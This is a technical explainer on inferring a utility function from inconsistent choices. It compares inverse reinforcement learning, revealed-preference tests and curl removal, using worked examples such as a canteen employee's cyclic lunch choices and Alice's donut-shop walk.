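# Inferring an agent's utility from inconsistent choices: inverse reinforcement learning, revealed preference and curl removal

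## Choices that no single utility function explains

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often want to know what an agent values when they can observe only what it does. The agent may be a shopper, a pigeon, a company or a piece of software. Researchers usually look for a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. When one exists, it summarizes a long record of choices in a short list of numbers and predicts choices between pairs of options the agent has not yet faced.

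Real choices, however, contradict one another. People order tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and keep doing things they wish they would stop. Three families of methods still extract a utility function from such choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes from machine learning and revealed-preference theory from economics, while curl removal is a newer and much less developed proposal that uses mathematics from physics. They differ in how they separate what the agent wants from error. This matters a good deal to people who try to make AI systems act on human values because, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in that field defines values through preferences, reward or utility.

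### When choices have a utility function

Preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks C at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, it also ranks C at least as high as A. Complete and transitive preferences put the options in order, with ties allowed, so each option can be given a number that matches its rank. Cyclic preferences can't be numbered this way. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

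These numbers show only the order of the agent's preferences, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences. To learn how much more an agent wants one thing than another, researchers usually look at its preferences among lotteries (gambles with known odds). If those preferences meet some further conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, they determine the utility function except for the zero and unit of its scale.

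Completeness poses little problem when the evidence consists of choices, since anyone who has to pick one of two options picks one. It seems less secure to those who think of a preference as a judgment, because a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The methods that follow start from behaviour, so most of the difficulty is with transitivity.

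The classic illustration of the problem with cyclic preferences is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955, in which a new recruit at a university holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but she prefers C to A because the pay gap is large. She therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. Economists use the sum that an exploiter could extract as the basis for a measure of inconsistency, the money pump index.

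However, a recruit who knew in advance that exactly these three offers were coming would take contract C and then refuse to trade further. Gustafsson constructs other sequences of offers that can be used to exploit even an agent with foresight, although philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires consistency. The more immediate problem for anyone who only wants to infer the recruit's utility function is that she does not have one.

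### Rewards, policies and planners

Many choices come in sequences, where each step changes what the agent can do next. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state, action or transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state. The agent's total is the sum of its rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

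*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for dinner. One branch of a donut shop is close to where she starts. A vegetarian café is farther away in another direction, and the shortest route to it passes a second branch of the donut shop. The states are the places where Alice can stand, the actions are the directions she can walk, and the reward function assigns a number to eating at each place. Alice's policy is to walk toward the café but go into the second donut shop when she reaches it.

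No reward for donuts or for the café makes Alice's walk her best option. If she wanted donuts most, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café most, she should have kept walking. Explaining her walk also requires a model of how she turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for the map from an agent's reward function to its policy, including its errors and biases. A perfect planner turns any reward function into the best policy for it. A planner that gives too much weight to whatever is within reach could turn a moderate preference for the café into Alice's walk.

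Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the original problem for agents without such flaws, which was to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For a flawed agent, the problem is to take its policy and an assumption about its planner, and find a reward function from which that planner would produce that policy. The result depends on the assumption, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Nobody has such an account, so any planner that a researcher writes down for a human will differ somewhat from the real one. This difference is called misspecification.

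### Four kinds of inconsistency

The word "inconsistent" covers several different things, and a method that copes well with one of them can fail badly on another.

The mildest inconsistency is random variation. A diner who slightly prefers soup to salad orders soup on seven days out of ten, though her utility function stays the same. Because the variation doesn't systematically favor either dish, more observation helps. Over a few hundred lunches, the share of soup orders stabilizes and shows which dish she prefers.

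Repeating the choices does not remove a cycle. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those cases she prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. This cycle arises because different comparisons depend on different considerations, not because she is careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a similar example from George Schumm, in which three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. Someone prefers the first box to the second for its red ornament, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one, with the other ornaments tied in each comparison.

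Preferences can also change with time or context. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent switches and takes the $100. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. In its simplest form, it divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. The $110 tomorrow is then worth 55, compared with 100 for the $100 now. A month ahead, the $110 is worth about 3.44 and the $100 about 3.23. The pseudonymous writer niplav, who has surveyed ways to repair inconsistent preferences, cites experiments that found hyperbolic discounting in pigeons too.

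Context can do the same without any delay. In an example from the *Preferences* entry, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her ranking of "apple" and "nothing" appears to have reversed. The philosopher John Broome's general answer to such cases is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, and under that description Erna is consistent. But as Gustafsson points out, if there are no limits on how finely outcomes can be described, any sequence of choices comes out consistent. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the same option before using any of the methods, and the choices themselves don't determine this.

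Steady bias is hard to detect because it looks like perfect consistency. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. Her choices do not vary from day to day, contain no cycle, and need not depend on what other options are available. A utility function that ranks smoking above not smoking fits her choices without error and will correctly predict what she does tomorrow, but it may still be wrong about what she values. Comparing her choices with one another cannot reveal the conflict between those choices and her values, and another year of the same observations would only make an observer more confident in the wrong answer.

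### Thirty choices among three options

Records of behaviour are seldom already sorted into these kinds, and sorting them is difficult. Suppose, for example, a canteen offers an employee a choice between two of three lunches (A, B and C) on each of thirty days, and each pair comes up ten times.

| Pair on offer | Choices for the more popular lunch | Choices for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 9 | B: 1 |
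| B and C | B: 6 | C: 4 |
| C and A | C: 6 | A: 4 |

By majority, the employee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. But only one of the three majorities is lopsided. The other two are close to an even split, and chance alone readily produces six out of ten. The cycle might come from random variation around an ordinary ranking, or it might be a real cycle like the ornament-box one, with two weak preferences. It might also be a context effect, if lunch C looks more appetising next to A than next to B, or a steady bias, if the canteen always puts C closest to the till and the employee reaches for whatever is nearest. These explanations lead to different utility functions, though a real cycle, taken at face value, leads to none.

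Every method below uses these same thirty choices, so any differences in the results come from the methods.

### What "true utility" could mean

Suppose one of the methods returns a number for each lunch. Whether those numbers are the employee's true utility depends on what "true utility" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

On the most modest reading, an agent's true utility function is the one that best summarizes and predicts its choices. Many economists take roughly this view of preferences. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the *Preferences* entry, hold that standard economics "does not address mental processes", and Ken Binmore argues that preferences only describe a pattern in choices and do not cause them. If that is right, a utility function can be wrong only by fitting or predicting choices badly, and the smoker's true utility function ranks cigarettes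 highest.

Others want a utility function to describe what causes the choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports that most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a kind of judgment that explains choice and is distinct from it. Daniel Hausman has argued for this view from the role of belief. Two students with the same ambitions may choose different degrees because they expect different results, so a ranking of degrees inferred from their choices alone mixes what they want with what they believe. A utility function can therefore predict choices perfectly and still be wrong about what causes them. The causal reading doesn't quickly settle the smoker's case either. Her craving and her wish to quit both influence her, and an observer would have to find out which belongs to her reward function and which to her planner.

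The most demanding reading defines true utility as what the agent would endorse. Richard Arneson's version, also cited in the *Preferences* entry, uses the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The smoker who wishes to quit would presumably rank quitting first. This sense matters most to anyone who wants to act on her behalf, but it is also the hardest to infer, because there seems to be no easy way to work out such preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

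Which of the three is worth having depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction for IRL. If a programmer wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred preferences do not have to match the demonstrator's intentions as long as they help the machine imitate, but they do have to match if the purpose is to understand the demonstrator's motives.

### Three ways to treat inconsistent choices

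IRL attributes inconsistent choices to errors in the agent's planning. The simplest versions assume random slips, and richer ones assume specific biases. IRL then looks for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely given those errors.

Revealed-preference theory starts with a test of whether any utility function could explain the choices. The basic test needs no model of error. When the choices fail, the theory provides ways to measure how badly they fail and to find the smallest correction that would let them pass.

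Curl removal represents preferences as arrows, each with a direction and a strength, and splits them into a part that has a utility function and a part that goes in circles. It keeps the first part as the agent's consistent "core" and discards the second. Aird proposed the method in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, based on suggestions by Justin Shovelain.

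## Treating inconsistency as noise

The simplest way to infer a utility function from contradictory choices is to assume that the agent has one and that chance accounts for the contradictions. To apply this to the canteen employee, a researcher has to specify how large the random influences on each choice are and how they are distributed, then find the utilities that make the thirty observed choices most probable.

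### From random errors to choice probabilities

Let u(A) be the utility of lunch A. Each day the employee chooses the lunch with the highest u(A) + e(A), where e(A) is a random error that changes from day to day. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that such errors are normally distributed. The algebra is easier with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

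With Gumbel errors, the probability that a lunch's total T falls below t is exp(−exp(u − t)). Now replace each total T with exp(−T), so that the highest total becomes the smallest number. The new numbers behave exactly like the waiting times of alarm clocks that go off at random, where the clock for a lunch with utility u has an average rate of exp(u). The employee takes the lunch whose clock goes off first. When several such clocks are running, the probability that a particular one goes off first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so

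P(A) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C)) + …].

This rule is called Boltzmann choice. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it differently in 1959, by assuming that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Erna, the dinner guest who took the apple only when there was also an orange, breaks that assumption. When there are only two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal u(A) − u(B). A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Developers of language models use the same formula to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward.

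### What the fit keeps of the thirty choices

Each time the employee picks A over B, the log-probability of the record changes by u(A) − ln(exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))). Adding up all thirty choices gives

13u(A) + 7u(B) + 10u(C) − 10 ln(exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) − 10 ln(exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C))) − 10 ln(exp(u(C)) + exp(u(A))).

The coefficients of the first three terms are the lunches' total wins. If employees choose A over B nine times and A over C four times, A has thirteen wins, and it makes no difference to the formula which lunch A beat. The three logarithm terms depend on how often each pair came up, but not on which lunch won. So once the canteen has fixed how often each pair is compared, the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each lunch's total wins.

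At the best fit, each lunch's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This gives utilities of about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. Only the differences between utilities matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

| Pair | Observed choices for the first lunch | Choices that the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 of 10 | 7.0 of 10 |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 4.0 of 10 |
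| C over A | 6 of 10 | 4.0 of 10 |

The fitted ranking is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. Under this ranking, thirteen of the thirty choices are errors: one of B over A, six of B over C and six of C over A. A's lopsided win over B raises A and lowers B, and this outweighs the narrow majorities for B over C and C over A.

Seven other sets of counts have the same totals and therefore yield exactly the same utilities, so no one can tell from the fitted utilities alone which set produced them. In one of them, A beats B seven times, C beats B six times and A beats C six times, which is an ordinary ranking with some noise and almost exactly what the model predicts. In another, B beats A seven times, A beats C ten times and C beats B ten times. An employee with those counts also goes in circles, but in the opposite direction from the original employee and far more decisively.

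A researcher can still use the information in the record to check the model, though. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, every day-by-day sequence of choices with the same win totals is equally probable, whatever the utilities are. Counting these sequences shows that a cycle in the same direction as the employee's, and at least as strong, should appear in about 3.7% of records with these totals. That is mild evidence against the model, but not yet evidence of a cyclic preference, because the model might be wrong about the shape of the noise.

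### Maximum-entropy IRL

The usual way to extend this idea to behaviour over time is to apply the Boltzmann formula to entire paths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed this method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each stretch of road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes. They assumed that a driver's reward for a path is a weighted sum, θ·f, where f is the path's feature counts (total miles of interstate, number of hard left turns and so on) and θ is the list of unknown weights.

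The method requires the model's expected feature counts to match the driver's average, f̃:

Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃.

Many distributions over paths satisfy this condition. Among them, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Any other choice would favour some paths over others for reasons that the feature counts don't supply. Solving this problem with one Lagrange multiplier for each feature gives

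P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, and the multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Two paths with the same reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

To find the weights, a computer repeatedly adjusts them in the direction f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path), the gap between the observed counts and the expected ones. Listing all the paths would take too long, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by working out how often the modelled driver visits each state, given the current weights:

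1. Set Z(s) = 1 for every state s where a path could end.
2. Work backwards for a fixed number of steps. For each action a in state s, compute Z(s, a), the sum over possible next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × exp(reward(s)) × Z(s′). Then add up Z(s, a) over all actions to get a new Z(s).
3. Compute the probability of each action, P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
4. Put the driver at the starting state with probability 1.
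5. Work forwards, using the action probabilities and the transition probabilities to find the chance that the driver is in each state at each step.
6. Add up these chances over all the steps to get the expected number of visits to each state.

Multiplying the visits to each state by that state's features and summing over states gives the expected feature counts. The difference between these counts and f̃ determines how the weights change, and the cycle repeats until the two match. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where the search could get stuck.

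In this scheme, a canteen choice is a path one step long, with a feature for each lunch. The feature counts are the win totals, so the matching condition is the same one that fixed the utilities at 0.42, 0 and −0.42. The scheme also loses the same kind of information on longer paths. Two drivers who make the same trips with the same average feature counts get the same reward weights, even if one drives much the same way every day and the other switches between opposite habits that cancel out.

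The taxi data came from 25 drivers over twelve weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The researchers dropped about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too cyclic (routes that loop back on themselves) or too noisy, so the results exclude the most erratic driving. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on 7,403 others. The model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. On 53% of the trips, it got at least 90% of the distance right. The fitted weights therefore help predict routes, but nobody had an independent record of what the drivers cared about, so the study can't show that the weights match it.

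The method can give misleading results when actions have uncertain outcomes. In that case, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the outcomes along it, an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Suppose one road always yields a reward of 2, while another yields 4 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is the same, but the average of exp(4) and exp(0) is almost four times exp(2), so the model predicts that a driver takes the risky road 79% of the time. If the driver actually took each road equally often, a researcher using the model would have to conclude that the risky road had some hidden drawback.

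*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the method's handling of chance one of its main theoretical drawbacks. According to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the formula selects the distribution closest to the natural dynamics of the environment among those that match the feature counts. That distribution can still differ from the natural dynamics, which helps explain why the fit can shift the odds of events that the driver doesn't control. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes the problem by maximising only the uncertainty in each action given the current state, which *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes as a discounted sum over the steps of a path. Under Ziebart's later version, the driver takes each road half the time.

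The original formula is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents as background the same exponential distribution over paths and the same gradient (observed minus expected feature counts).

### Slack variables and Bayesian IRL

Inconsistency can also be treated as noise without a probability distribution. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) does this to teach mobile robots from example routes. It looks for reward weights that make each example better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from the example. Human examples seldom allow this, so every example gets a slack variable, which measures how far it falls short. The algorithm then minimises the size of the weights plus a penalty on the slack. This produces a reward function and a measure of the behaviour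 it fails to explain, but no estimate of how often the agent will do one thing rather than another. Ziebart and colleagues object that the approach copes poorly when no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with imperfect demonstrators. On the taxi trips, maximum margin planning matched 75.3% of the distance.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to one action at a time. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The agent can therefore err at every step, but it values each action as though it will make no later errors. Ramachandran and Amir combine these probabilities with a prior over reward functions to obtain a posterior,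 which is the probability of each reward function given the behaviour. If several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, the posterior spreads probability across them.

They tested the method on simulated agents in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One agent had not finished learning its policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the posterior mean came closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's original algorithm. This tests recovery more directly than the taxi study because the researchers set the rewards themselves, though both agents were fairly competent.

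Putting the noise on paths rather than actions can change the predictions even when all the rewards are equal. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Noise on entire paths gives each route a probability of one third. Noise on actions gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, and it gives different probabilities for the journey back. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the action-based model, because equally rewarding routes should be equally likely. That seems right if the three routes are really different. But if the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver who cares only about the main direction might well take the separate route half the time, as the action-based model predicts. Luce's rule draws a similar complaint, because adding a near-copy of one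 option takes choices from all the others.

### Carelessness and the scale of utility

Ramachandran and Amir's α is a rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably an agent picks the better option. Researchers often write it as β and use it in Boltzmann choice, where the probability of choosing an option with utility u is proportional to exp(βu). When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that the agent chooses the best option approaches one.

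Choice data cannot identify β separately from the scale of u, however many choices are recorded, because the formula contains only their product. The canteen employee might have β = 1 and utilities of 0.42, 0 and −0.42, or β = 0.1 and utilities of 4.2, 0 and −4.2. In the first case the employee is attentive but has weak preferences about lunch, and in the second the employee has strong preferences but is very careless. Either way, the employee chooses A over B 70% of the time. The same problem arises with sequential behaviour, since doubling every reward also doubles every Q*, and halving α then restores the original probabilities.

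A prior distribution can make the ambiguity seem to disappear. If a researcher assumes that no reward exceeds some maximum, the posterior will favour certain values of α over others, but that is because of the maximum the researcher picked. Better information has to come from outside the choices. If the options include sums of money, for example, the researcher can define the unit of utility as one dollar and measure carelessness per dollar. Without such information, the researcher has no basis for claiming that one person wants a thing more than another does, since their fitted utilities may differ only because one of them was more careful.

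### Testing whether a cycle is noise

Fitting a utility function to an agent's choices does not show whether the agent had one. The traditional check is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Any model with a fixed utility for each option and the same symmetric error in every comparison meets this requirement, because the agent then chooses the option with higher utility more than half the time.

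The employee's majorities violate weak stochastic transitivity, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so the real probability of choosing C over A could easily be one half or less. The Bradley–Terry model fit the same thirty choices less well because it requires the strengths of the preferences to add up, while weak stochastic transitivity restricts only their directions.

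Even a proven violation would not show that the agent has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the venue nearest to where she has just taught. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive. Condorcet found the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

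Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which allows the agent's ranking to change from one occasion to the next as long as it is always transitive. Any ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". An average over many rankings has the same limits, so the probabilities of these three choices must add up to at least 1 and at most 2. This is the triangle inequality. For up to five options, with no ties allowed, these inequalities are the only constraints on a mixture of rankings.

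The academic's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. The canteen employee's add up to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1 and fail, but the standard error of that sum is about 0.24, so the excess could easily be chance. With the same proportions, rejecting a mixture of rankings at the usual 5% level would take roughly 150 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues also describe a second academic whose sum is 2.1. She chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. Her majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities.

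The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Neighbouring gambles had such similar chances that a person might ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize, but choose the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to such cycles, and gave each all ten pairs twenty times, with other gambles in between. He concluded that some of them had consistently cyclic preferences.

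The statistical evidence for this famous conclusion proved weak. As Regenwetter and colleagues report, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under a correct test. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but the models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities, six of the eight participants violated them, but only one did so significantly.

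They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made twenty choices for every pair in three sets of gambles: a modern version of Tversky's, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Two of the 54 resulting records broke the limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test rejected 76.6% of randomly chosen alternatives to the mixture model, so it was not simply too weak to detect violations.

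The experiment also shows why the number of cycles is a poor measure of inconsistency. The two significant records contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but twelve records that passed the test contained more than 29. A nearly indifferent person produces many cycles by chance, while a few firm choices that conflict with each other can be much harder to attribute to chance.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but argued that the triangle inequality has the same flaw as the test it replaced. For example, a person who compares A, B and C in each of 100 sessions might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 of them, and have the reverse preferences in the other 34. Her preferences are intransitive in every session, but she passes the test because the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are each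 0.66 and add up to 1.98, which is below the limit of 2.

Birnbaum's remedy is to look at patterns within a session. His model assumes that a person has fixed preferences during a session, possibly cyclic, and makes independent errors when reporting them. Presenting the same pair twice in a session reveals the error rate e, because a person with fixed preferences contradicts herself with probability 2e(1 − e). He illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 sessions. The data satisfy the triangle inequality, but the best transitive version of his model fits them badly, while a version in which the person's true preferences are cyclic in about two thirds of the sessions fits almost perfectly. He also presents evidence that real data fit his assumption of independent errors better than Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption of independent choices.

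The canteen's table only has totals for each pair, so a researcher cannot apply Birnbaum's method to it. If the canteen had offered the three pairs on successive days and recorded the choices in order, the researcher could at least count how many of the ten rounds were cyclic.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gamble experiment and fit a model in which people compare gambles first on the prize and then on the chance of winning, and add up the differences. The model fits most individual records very well, and many of those records violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. A mixture of rankings could also produce such violations, but it would not predict their direction.

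### Response times

All these tests use how often the agent chooses each option to determine which one she prefers. This assumes that errors don't lead her to choose the worse option more than half the time. Suppose that on six days out of ten the employee finds C better than A by 1 unit, and on the other four days she finds A better than C by 4 units. She chooses C 60% of the time, but C's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so A is better on average. If her utilities are these averages, she ranks the lunches A, B, C and has no cycle. More observations of the same kind would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

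*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) replaces the assumption about the shape of the errors with data on how long each choice takes. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so the choices made within any given time limit are those where the difference felt larger than some threshold. If someone chooses C more often than A within every time limit, then differences above any given size favour C at least as often as A, and the average difference must favour C. This argument requires that errors average zero and that response times fall as the difference grows, but the errors can otherwise have any shape.

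In the lopsided case, the four choices of A would be quick and the six choices of C slow. A would be chosen more often within short time limits and C within long ones, so the method would not identify a preference. That is better than a majority count, which would wrongly rank C above A. The method also has little downside when the usual assumptions are right, because standard random-utility models and drift-diffusion models (in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision) always produce response times that meet the condition.

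Stronger assumptions about the errors allow more inferences. If the errors are symmetric, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer can infer preferences between some pairs of options that the agent has never faced. If the errors also have the same distribution for every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model, their method can predict how often the agent will choose each option in a new pair.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) extended the approach to agents whose preferences may be cyclic and applied it to two datasets. They found that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity reflected real cyclic preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain. This goes against Regenwetter and colleagues, but the two results are compatible in principle, since a record of choices can satisfy the triangle inequality and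 still contain cycles.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues studied another supposed error in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This switch violates expected utility theory, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Other researchers had shown that, under common assumptions, noise could produce the switch, since smaller chances bring the gambles closer in value and push choices toward an even split. Using response times and weaker assumptions, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a systematic preference for the switch that noise could not explain. An analyst who assumed the usual error distribution would have discarded part of these people's preferences as error.

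Response times measure only how strongly an option attracts someone at the moment of choice. If the smoker who wants to quit reaches for every cigarette without hesitation, her response times will indicate a clear preference for smoking.

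## Modelling the agent's biases

A researcher who suspects a systematic bias can include it in the model of how the agent plans, then infer the reward and the bias together. This changes only the formula for the probability of each choice, but it can reverse the conclusion about what the agent prefers.

### A preference reversal in numbers

Suppose someone chooses ten times between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and always takes the $100. She also chooses ten times between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and always takes the $110.

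The crudest noise-only model treats both offers as the same choice, between $100 and $110 a day later. She picks each side ten times out of twenty, so the model makes her indifferent. A better version adds exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor δ, which is at most 1. If the $100 is d days away, it beats the $110 by

100δ^d − 110δ^(d+1) = δ^d (100 − 110δ).

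The sign of this difference doesn't depend on d, so the model cannot predict a switch. With Boltzmann noise, its best fit makes her extremely impatient, with a δ such as one half. Under this fit, she takes $100 now almost every time, but sums a month away are worth so little to her that she picks between them at random. The model therefore predicts that she takes the distant $110 five times out of ten, but she actually took it every time.

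Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the agent discounts. She takes the immediate $100 if 100 > 110/(1 + k), which holds when k is above 0.1. She takes the distant $110 for any k, because 110/(1 + 31k) is always larger than 100/(1 + 30k). Any k above 0.1 therefore fits all twenty choices without noise, and she values $110 more than $100 once the delays are set aside.

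Offers at other delays would reveal k. If utility is proportional to money, the two rewards tie at nine days when k is 1 (both are worth 10) and at five days when k is 0.2 (both are worth 50). No value of k produces a tie at ten days or more. Someone who reliably takes the $100 when it is two weeks away therefore does not discount in this way, and the researcher needs another explanation.

### Agents who do or don't foresee temptation

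A discount formula is not yet a planner, because someone who takes several steps also has to predict what she will do later. Evans and colleagues built this prediction into a recursive rule. The agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α EU(a; s, d)), where

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1).

Here U is the utility function, α sets the noise, d is how many steps ahead the agent is looking, and a′ is the action it expects to take in the next state s′. When the agent acts, d is zero. To value one step, it has to predict the next one, which it values with the same formula, and so on to the end of the walk.

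Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways of making the prediction. A naive agent draws a′ from its choice rule at delay d + 1, as if its future self would weigh the options the way it weighs them today. A sophisticated agent draws a′ from the rule at delay zero, which it will actually follow when it gets there.

Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the second donut shop, behaves like a naive agent. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and the café is worth 18. The first donut shop is five steps from the start, the second is six, and the café is eight. At the start, the café's discounted value is 18/9 = 2 and the nearer donut shop's is 10/6, or about 1.67, so she heads for the café. Five steps later, she is one step from the second donut shop and three from the café. The donut's discounted value is now 10/2 = 5 and the café's is 18/4 = 4.5, so she goes into the donut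 shop.

With these distances, Alice would take this walk only if the café were worth between 15 and 20 to her. Below 15 she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above 20 she would have walked past the second one. Her walk therefore implies that she values the café more than a donut shop, even though she ends up at a donut shop.

A sophisticated agent called Beth has the same utilities but knows that she would give in. She therefore values the route past the second donut shop at only about 1.43, the value of a donut six steps away. A nine-step detour to the café avoids that shop and is worth 1.8, so she takes it. If the detour were ten steps long, it would be worth 1.64, and she would go to the nearer donut shop instead.

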